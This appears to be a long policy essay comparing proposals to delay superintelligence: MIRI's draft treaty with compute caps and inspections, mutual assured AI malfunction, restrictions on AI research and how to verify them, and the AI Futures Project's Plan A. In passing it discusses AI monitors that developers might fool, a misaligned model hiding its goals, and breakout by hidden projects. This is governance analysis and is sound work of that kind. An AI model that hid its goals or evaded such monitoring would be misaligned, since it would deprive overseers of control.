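| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
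| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or linked | More than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few hobbyists. The chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier examples.

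Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed maximum. But the draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in December 2024. The draft also restricts research because a developer could then surpass DeepSeek-V3 while staying within the limit.

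The August 2025 draft also assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It warned that once models could do so, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which is harder to check. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, governments would need those controls from the start.

### Chips, outsiders and enforcement

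Members would have 120 days to register their larger chip clusters and move them to monitored sites. An appendix gives a more realistic timetable for finding clusters, in which authorities are expected to register those of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China, and 1,000 of these chips could complete a banned training run in 12 days.

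Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to shared sites and use them remotely. People could keep using existing AI models. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The council could also limit chip production so that no country built up enough hardware for a rapid breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back).

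Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and computers. These restrictions would put great pressure on small countries, which might see them as coercion.

If anyone appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, visa bans, asset seizures and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed or there was no time to try them, a member could use "Protective Actions", such as hacking a project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. These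 rules would also apply to countries that never signed, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

### A gradual start and an uncertain end

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign this treaty. Their example of a gradual path begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other vital systems. The two countries would then set up secure lines of communication, tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. The full treaty would take effect only after they had negotiated the limits and tested ways of checking them.

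Its duration is unlimited, potentially decades. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a record of solving alignment problems over several years
- agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse
- a single AI project under global monitoring

The treaty text contains no conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Governments could add them, but the council would have to agree to any change. China or the United States could therefore prevent a restart even if every expert thought it safe. The five-year limit that Finke recommends would at least force governments to reconsider whether to allow one.

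### What happened to earlier treaties

Scher and colleagues borrowed many of their clauses from arms control treaties. They say those treaties show that governments can accept such clauses, but not that the clauses will work against superintelligence.

| Clause in the draft | Earlier treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A general prohibition, with access to safe uses | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 191 countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew before its 2006 test |
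| Limits below what members already have | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Navies scrapped dozens of large warships, but Japan withdrew and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| A numerical cap | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | The superpowers took until 1990 to bring it into force, after agreeing on better checks |
| No interference with satellites and other national monitoring | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
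| Inspectors at factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | The superpowers eliminated a whole class of missiles, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Inspections of suspected sites at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Members destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

Treaties on ordinary weapons have a respectable record. Several held for decades, and some led to the destruction of a great many weapons before they ended. A superintelligence treaty would have to meet a much higher standard, because one hidden superintelligence might be decisive, while a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries that had thousands.

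The draft would require a year's notice from any country that wants to leave, to avoid a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later nuclear tests. During that year, the country would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for this. A country determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the clause mainly gives other countries an early warning and a legal argument for acting.

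### One suspicious smelter

Suppose Canada suspects that an aluminium smelter in China conceals an undeclared data centre. Smelters use enormous amounts of electricity, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all of them. The case would go through these steps:

1. Canada tells China, the council and the head of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
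2. If the explanation is unconvincing, Canada can ask the council for an inspection. The council can request more documents and hold closed technical meetings.
3. If the council agrees, China must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials can watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Canada and China must both approve the inspectors, and each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.
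4. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

The third step is a problem because an inspection needs consensus on a council whose founding members are China and the United States. China could block an inspection of its own smelter, and the United States could block one of a site in Nevada. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft names as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, but no country has ever requested one.

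The timetable is also too slow to stop some banned training runs. By the draft's figures, 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, before China had to answer Canada's first message. A run a hundred times larger would take about four months, which leaves time to intervene if Canada noticed the site early.

If China blocked the inspection, Canada could seek evidence from spies, satellites or a whistleblower, who would be offered asylum by members. With credible evidence, Canada could take Protective Actions without the council's approval, though in practice it would leave that to the United States. So between the two strongest members, the treaty ultimately depends on each being willing to attack the other's data centres. Abecassis, one of the draft's four writers, calls the arrangement a defensive military coalition and compares it with former enemies who joined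 forces against an urgent common threat.

### The price of the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge substantial drawbacks to their draft treaty. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and the industry and its investors would lose money. Inspectors could leak secrets. Governments might misuse their new powers to monitor computers and researchers, but Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is strongest for people who think someone could control it. If nobody could, as MIRI fears, the better argument for the treaty is human survival.

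Nora Belrose's warning that the institutions enforcing a pause could become tyrannical applies to the MIRI draft more than to most, since it has no end date. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that countries would voluntarily give up dangerous capabilities that their armed forces want, and they expect countries to break a treaty that has neither reliable checks nor a threat of force behind it. The MIRI draft, published eight months later, includes both, but the force it threatens is the same kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to use without waiting for a treaty.

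### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

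A state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that disrupt a rival's training runs. If the rival continued, the state could openly attack its data centres or their power supply, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this sequence of responses in advance, build data centres away from cities and let each other see enough to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. States would also have to leave their own AI projects open to attack, since the threat would not deter a state that could protect itself.

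MAIM therefore requires each state to be able to see what its rival is doing, make a credible threat, and make reasonably clear what would trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the attack must come early enough to prevent the next generation of AI, not just damage the current one.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can mislead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, the gain from a successful strike must exceed (1 − p) × D ÷ p, where p is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If D is 100 and p is 10%, the gain must exceed 900. If p is 90%, a gain of about 11 is enough. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore deter a first strike by keeping p low.

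A country that lost the race to a controllable superintelligence might have no way to retaliate, so it would have to act before the winner finished building it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this. It says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles attacks on Iran's nuclear programme more than Cold War retaliation, and needs to last only until states can build a more dependable system. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, and China is far more dangerous to attack today.

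### Can states see the danger in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries mainly that states will misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying to prevent such mistakes also helps a state steal its rival's methods.

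Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking when states see a threat makes each false alarm more dangerous. They argue more persuasively that states could use inspections to reduce false alarms.

Deterrence is harder if AI advances quickly. David Abecassis has argued that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this process to take months or years. Even if they are right, in that time spies would have to notice it, analysts would have to understand it, and leaders would have to decide whether to risk a war.

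Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI development has no clear trigger for retaliation comparable to a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter, since nobody has taken down the United States' power grid even though the country has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response.

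The trigger looked clearer in 2025 than it does now. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct the work. If their role keeps shrinking gradually, a rival would have trouble telling when the trigger had been met. States could instead choose a trigger they can measure, such as a limit on the chips available for AI research, but they would need an agreement to verify compliance.

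### Would anyone believe the threat?

Attacking a data centre might start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. An attack might also fail, because developers can rebuild data centres, bury them or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's sites are too large and hot to hide easily, that defending them would slow a developer down, and that a state could start with small attacks to show it was serious.

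Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another difficulty: a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If winning is worth 10 and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, trying is worth 2 on average to a country that would lose only its project. Giving up is worth nothing, so the country will try. The threat of sabotage deters it only if a successful attack also does more than 2.5 units of other damage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on defence, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify tougher measures. These pressures may be enough to slow a country down, but the reply also means that effective deterrence requires attacks that do more than stop the AI.

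*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, estimates a chance of about 25% that deterrence delays AI by at least six months. Delaney multiplied a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China then carries out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can be unreliable even if each step is plausible.

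American security experts are also moving away from MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and other consequences for anyone who sabotages or steals its AI. If this worked, it would remove the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable.

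### Comparing the two approaches

Deterrence requires less trust at the start than a treaty does. Governments already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks, and they can continue without an agreement, whereas the MIRI treaty would require them to admit foreign inspectors and give up hardware they might later need. The difference shrinks over time, because a state that gives in to a threat must trust its rival to stop too. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

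The treaty should be more stable than deterrence if governments can bring it into force. It would stop development well below the frontier, so a cheater would have further to go before becoming dangerous. Under deterrence, rivals keep advancing towards the point where each might attack, and they may have less and less time to react before a rival's breakout becomes decisive. A slower, jointly verified path like the one in Axios' *First look* (2026) falls between the two.

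Both a treaty and deterrence could lead to war. A treaty with working inspections would give governments ways to settle a false alarm before anyone attacked. But it would also permit strikes on countries that had never agreed to it, and a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might ignore its promise not to retaliate. Deterrence threatens fewer countries, but states would have to rely more on suspicion to judge what their rivals were doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that hidden cyberattacks could leave a state unaware of how badly a rival had weakened it, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win.

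Governments could reduce the motive for an attack as well as threaten one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. Delaney doubts that an earlier promise could bind a country once it became dominant, but thinks work on verification is worthwhile whichever strategy governments choose. Verification could let Canada learn what was in the smelter without having to trust China or attack it.

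## Limits on research, and whether they can be checked

A cap on training compute becomes weaker as researchers find better methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will be 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient after five years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would then allow developers to train a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

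Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but after five years it would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about seven weeks at the speed the draft assumes. Inspectors already struggle to find clusters of a few hundred chips and could not find every individual chip. Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well as computing power.

### How fast a cap weakens

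The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. Later estimates range from about half that to 20 times as much. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of 1.6 times a year if training data and model size stay the same. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5, based mainly on the computing needed to run a model rather than to train it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how little training later models need to match earlier ones.

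| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The 2024 study | 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| MIRI | 60 times | 8 × 10³² FLOP |

Progress can hardly continue at the last rate for five years. If all 20 million of today's advanced chips performed like an H100, they would need about 1,300 years to carry out 8 × 10³² operations. Gundlach's figure is too low to use in judging a treaty that limits only operations, because developers could also use better data. Distillation, for example, gave an early small model called DistilBERT 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute.

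A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the most important inventions help mainly in larger training runs, developers would gain much less from them under a cap. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with limited computing power might learn to make better use of small runs, as academics already do.

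Research can take very little computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the smallest run that would need approval under the MIRI draft. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the total computing used was higher.

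Using AI to do AI research could make the cap weaken faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If algorithmic efficiency also improved at twice the pace, it would rise ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the cap would weaken as much in two and a half years as it otherwise would in five. This is only a rough guide, since METR did not measure savings in computing and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

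Tadepalli modelled whether automated research could keep accelerating without any new chips or staff. It did in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability that it will happen. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would limit. That limit may restrict AI researchers less than human ones. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used a small budget for experiments about 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts. But a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results could hold back millions of AI researchers.

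### What governments would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading training over many sites, designing better AI chips and improving how factories make them. Work on AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

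The draft concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". But it warns that a cap could fail suddenly as well as gradually, because a single invention might undermine it. The Transformer alone brought roughly two years of progress. Researchers might even find an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips.

IFP proposes a milder policy in which governments would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new applications of existing AI. This would spare officials from judging every research idea, but they would need a reliable way to measure how far a company had automated its research.

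### Who would be monitored, and how

Ideas are harder to track than chips because researchers can take them across borders in their heads, and other people may think of them independently. Scher therefore looks for evidence in what researchers say, write and run on their computers, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, considers three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or others with few resources.

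Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors would focus on them and on organisations whose legal work was close to banned research. These organisations would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Scher lists 28 measures, and the table below groups the ones that could reveal a violation.

| Method | What it could reveal | What people would have to accept | Main weakness |
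|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects | Very little | Someone has to be willing to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects, suspicious hiring and chip rentals | Intercepted messages and financial tracking | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Interviews, possibly with lie detectors | Banned work by a particular researcher | Questioning by inspectors | People can lie, and polygraphs are not proven to be reliable |
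| Searches and sting operations | Notes and files, or people willing to join a secret project | Searches of property and computers, and undercover agents | Inspectors need to know where to look |
| Resident auditors, company records and signed statements | Banned work at a declared organisation | Outsiders in the office and access to internal records | A skilled cheat could sign a false statement |
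| Monitoring software and secure workplaces | Banned work on office computers | Constant monitoring and no personal devices at work | Researchers could work elsewhere |
| Automated code review | New training methods | An AI system reading all code and perhaps research documents | Developers might bypass or fool the system |
| Review of research plans and papers | Banned work that researchers propose, perhaps by accident | Official review before starting work or publishing | It is hard to predict where research will lead |
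| Monitoring of computing use | Experiments, new training methods, and AI models doing banned research | Inspection of training code, data and what users ask AI models | It covers only chips that inspectors know about |
| Tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in capability | Access to models, preferably before release | A gain is a reason to investigate, not proof |
| Checks on chip design and manufacturing | Banned improvements to chips | Access to commercial designs | It does not detect better algorithms |

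The remaining measures are meant to prevent violations. For example, governments could educate researchers about the rules, keep existing algorithms secret and stop developers from building or sharing AI that can do AI research.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects. Whistleblowing is also among the easiest methods to introduce. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated reviews of code and AI use, which would show information to a human inspector only when necessary.

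Reviewing large training runs could also make secret research less useful. A hidden laboratory might discover a better algorithm with a few dozen chips, but to train a powerful model, it would probably want to use a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. The inspectors could then notice the unfamiliar method in the training code. This check would not work if the laboratory had enough hidden chips to train the model itself.

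Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. A violator currently needs both experts and chips, but AI that could do the research would remove the need for experts, who make up most of the potential whistleblowers. The paper leaves open how easy the restrictions would be to verify, and gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

A ban could still have a large effect without perfect verification, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors would leave. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cap would weaken as much in 10 to 100 years as it now does in one. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing 90% of them would prevent fewer than 90% of discoveries, and AI could replace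 some of those who left.

### Earlier attempts to restrict research

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if someone outside the government discovered it. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb from public information, and they succeeded. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

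Nuclear weapons have remained rare largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult to make. Every bomb needs a substantial amount of this material, whatever its design. Chips similarly limit who can build frontier AI, but better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs.

Restrictions on cryptography were less successful. The United States treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules until 1996 and issued hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program that soon spread worldwide over the internet. Secrecy did not prevent rediscovery either. British intelligence researchers secretly invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s, and American academics independently published the idea in 1976. AI algorithms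 are similarly easy to copy and commercially valuable.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born, although scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and human embryos for stem cells in 2013. Cloning is dangerous for the child, carries a strong stigma and would give a country no advantage over its rivals. Even so, a single scientist can break such a norm. He Jiankui, a researcher in China, edited the genes of human embryos, and the world learned of it in 2018 only after twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

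Research on dangerous viruses shows how hard it is to decide what to restrict. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and journals published both papers in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding experiments that could make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects, and scientists disagreed about which experiments the rule should cover. The funding pause did not bind laboratories that relied on other money.

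Secrecy alone has a poor record in these cases. Restrictions lasted longer when few people wanted the result or when people needed scarce materials to use the knowledge. Many companies and governments want better AI, so limits on AI research would probably depend on continued control of chips.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious harm is to academic freedom. A ban on teaching or publishing certain algorithms would restrict mathematics and computer science at universities as well as companies. American courts might reject such a ban as a violation of free speech, since the *Progressive* case left that question unresolved. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research.

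The draft treaty's reply is that if algorithms keep improving, governments may eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which would intrude on far more people. This is a good argument for a narrow ban, but the ban might not stay narrow, because the draft lets officials redefine restricted research without negotiating a new treaty.

Officials would also struggle to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, does both. A method for finding a model's mistakes can help developers improve the model by correcting them. Scher leaves open which research governments should ban, so nobody can yet test how well the proposed checks would distinguish banned from permitted research.

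Registering research plans in advance would let researchers find out whether a project was allowed before they began, and those who avoided registration could not easily claim an honest mistake. Governments could also allow some borderline safety work under monitoring. However, waiting for approval would slow the safety research that a pause is meant to make time for.

If a dangerous model were openly published, governments could not confirm that everyone had later deleted their copies. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). If the model could do AI research, monitoring human researchers would be much less effective.

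Barnett's answer is to stop developers from training such models. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett did not consider catastrophically dangerous in August 2026. But METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Raschka put the best downloadable model only about three months behind the best closed ones in December. If the scores behind that comparison are a fair guide to research ability, anyone may soon be able to download a model that can speed up AI research. An agreement made after that would have to cover even the small groups of chips that can run such a model, and those are the hardest for inspectors to find.

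## A long pause agreed by the United States and China, and how long it could hold

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid publishing research that makes AI much more capable, whereas the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI companies to publish almost all of it. On 9 July 2026 the group released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which ended with AI either killing everyone or leaving a few people permanently in charge.

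The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the story's main convention in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The story can therefore help readers judge whether a deal would hold if a partner were untrustworthy, but not whether the United States would ever offer one.

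### What the two countries would do

In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. In 2029 the American president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Each country declares its computing sites, and the world stops new training runs while the two countries negotiate. They take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. The AI Futures Project expects these measures to account for 98.5% of existing chips.

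Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise together. In 2035 they pause once AI surpasses the top human experts in every field, and they restart in 2040. If researchers still cannot make a superintelligence safe by then, the pause can continue.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives four principles behind the plan. The first is to delay rapid AI self-improvement until people can control the result. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be too short because a misaligned model might hide its goals and developers might have to abandon a design and start again several times. During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs would work on safety inside guarded data centres, watched by AIs from other companies and countries.

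The second principle is "total research transparency". Companies would publish their algorithms and training methods, so that outsiders could spot unsafe work and nobody could secretly train AI to serve a company or a president. Customers' conversations and the weights of the best models would stay private. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the plan keeps the weights closed because a hidden project could use a downloaded model to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could strip out its safeguards.

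The third is to spread AI widely, so that no single company or government controls all the expert-level AI. This should follow from the first two, since rivals can catch up when the leaders have stopped and their methods are public.

The last principle is to make progress reversible. Computing power would keep growing under the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the resumed race would be much faster. The two governments would therefore put their new data centres where the other side could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

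Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

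### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think the plan is unnecessary. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds it implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz wants governments to consider the plan seriously, but agrees that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

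Séb Krier, a former British official, prefers ordinary trial and error, with precautions for narrow risks such as engineered diseases. He also objects that Plan A resembles central planning and would give governments tools for repression. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that ten more years would allow far more trial and error, and that each country would still regulate its own companies. It adds that the US government can already look inside data centres. That last reply is weak because always-running equipment is easier to abuse than a legal power that officials have to invoke.

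The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* shows how little privacy the plan guarantees. Worldwide, companies could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents to answer customers without keeping any records, and another 100 million with partial privacy protection. The cap for computing without privacy protection is 100 billion, so private use would make up about 0.1% of the total. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use, which suggests that governments could drop these limits.

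Other critics doubt that the two countries would agree to a pause. China leads the United States in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that being a few months behind in AI will ruin it. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but says that the United States would have more reason to want one if China caught up. Even so, both countries would have to want a deal at the same time.

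The same critique points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the president telephones Xi Jinping. "They yell at each other", and Xi eventually agrees. If he had refused, the plan's only remedy would have been for the two countries to wreck each other's data centres. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly despite distrusting one another. But those allies were fighting a visible enemy, whereas two governments that disagree about whether a training method is dangerous may not agree that they face a threat.

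In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that the deal would work without trust, arguing that each side would have to trust the other's first declaration, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project itself admits that some essential work on verification has not started or is behind schedule.

A third group finds Plan A too permissive. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He would rather shut development down, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to do so. A LessWrong commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the world could run millions of expert-level AIs for years without producing superintelligence well before 2040. Another commenter, on the AI Futures Project announcement,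 fears that open publication will help someone find an algorithm that needs only modest hardware.

The AI Futures Project takes the case for a shutdown seriously, but expects that even a well-run one could collapse within a decade or so and start a more dangerous race. It cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted about 30 years. It also calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive, so the world should finish its safety work before then. It says people should prefer a shutdown if they expect the agreement to be stable and think stronger AI would add little to safety research.

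### The chips that pile up

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make its collapse more dangerous. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use every published algorithm that regulators had banned.

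The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this. But if inspectors needed several days to detect a breach, they could be too late, and the other country would have to act on their finding almost immediately. Davidson's main doubt is whether it would choose to attack. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from attacking by threatening retaliation, whereas Plan A needs a country to attack even though it will lose its own data centres in return. That country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would otherwise soon replace the destroyed data centres.

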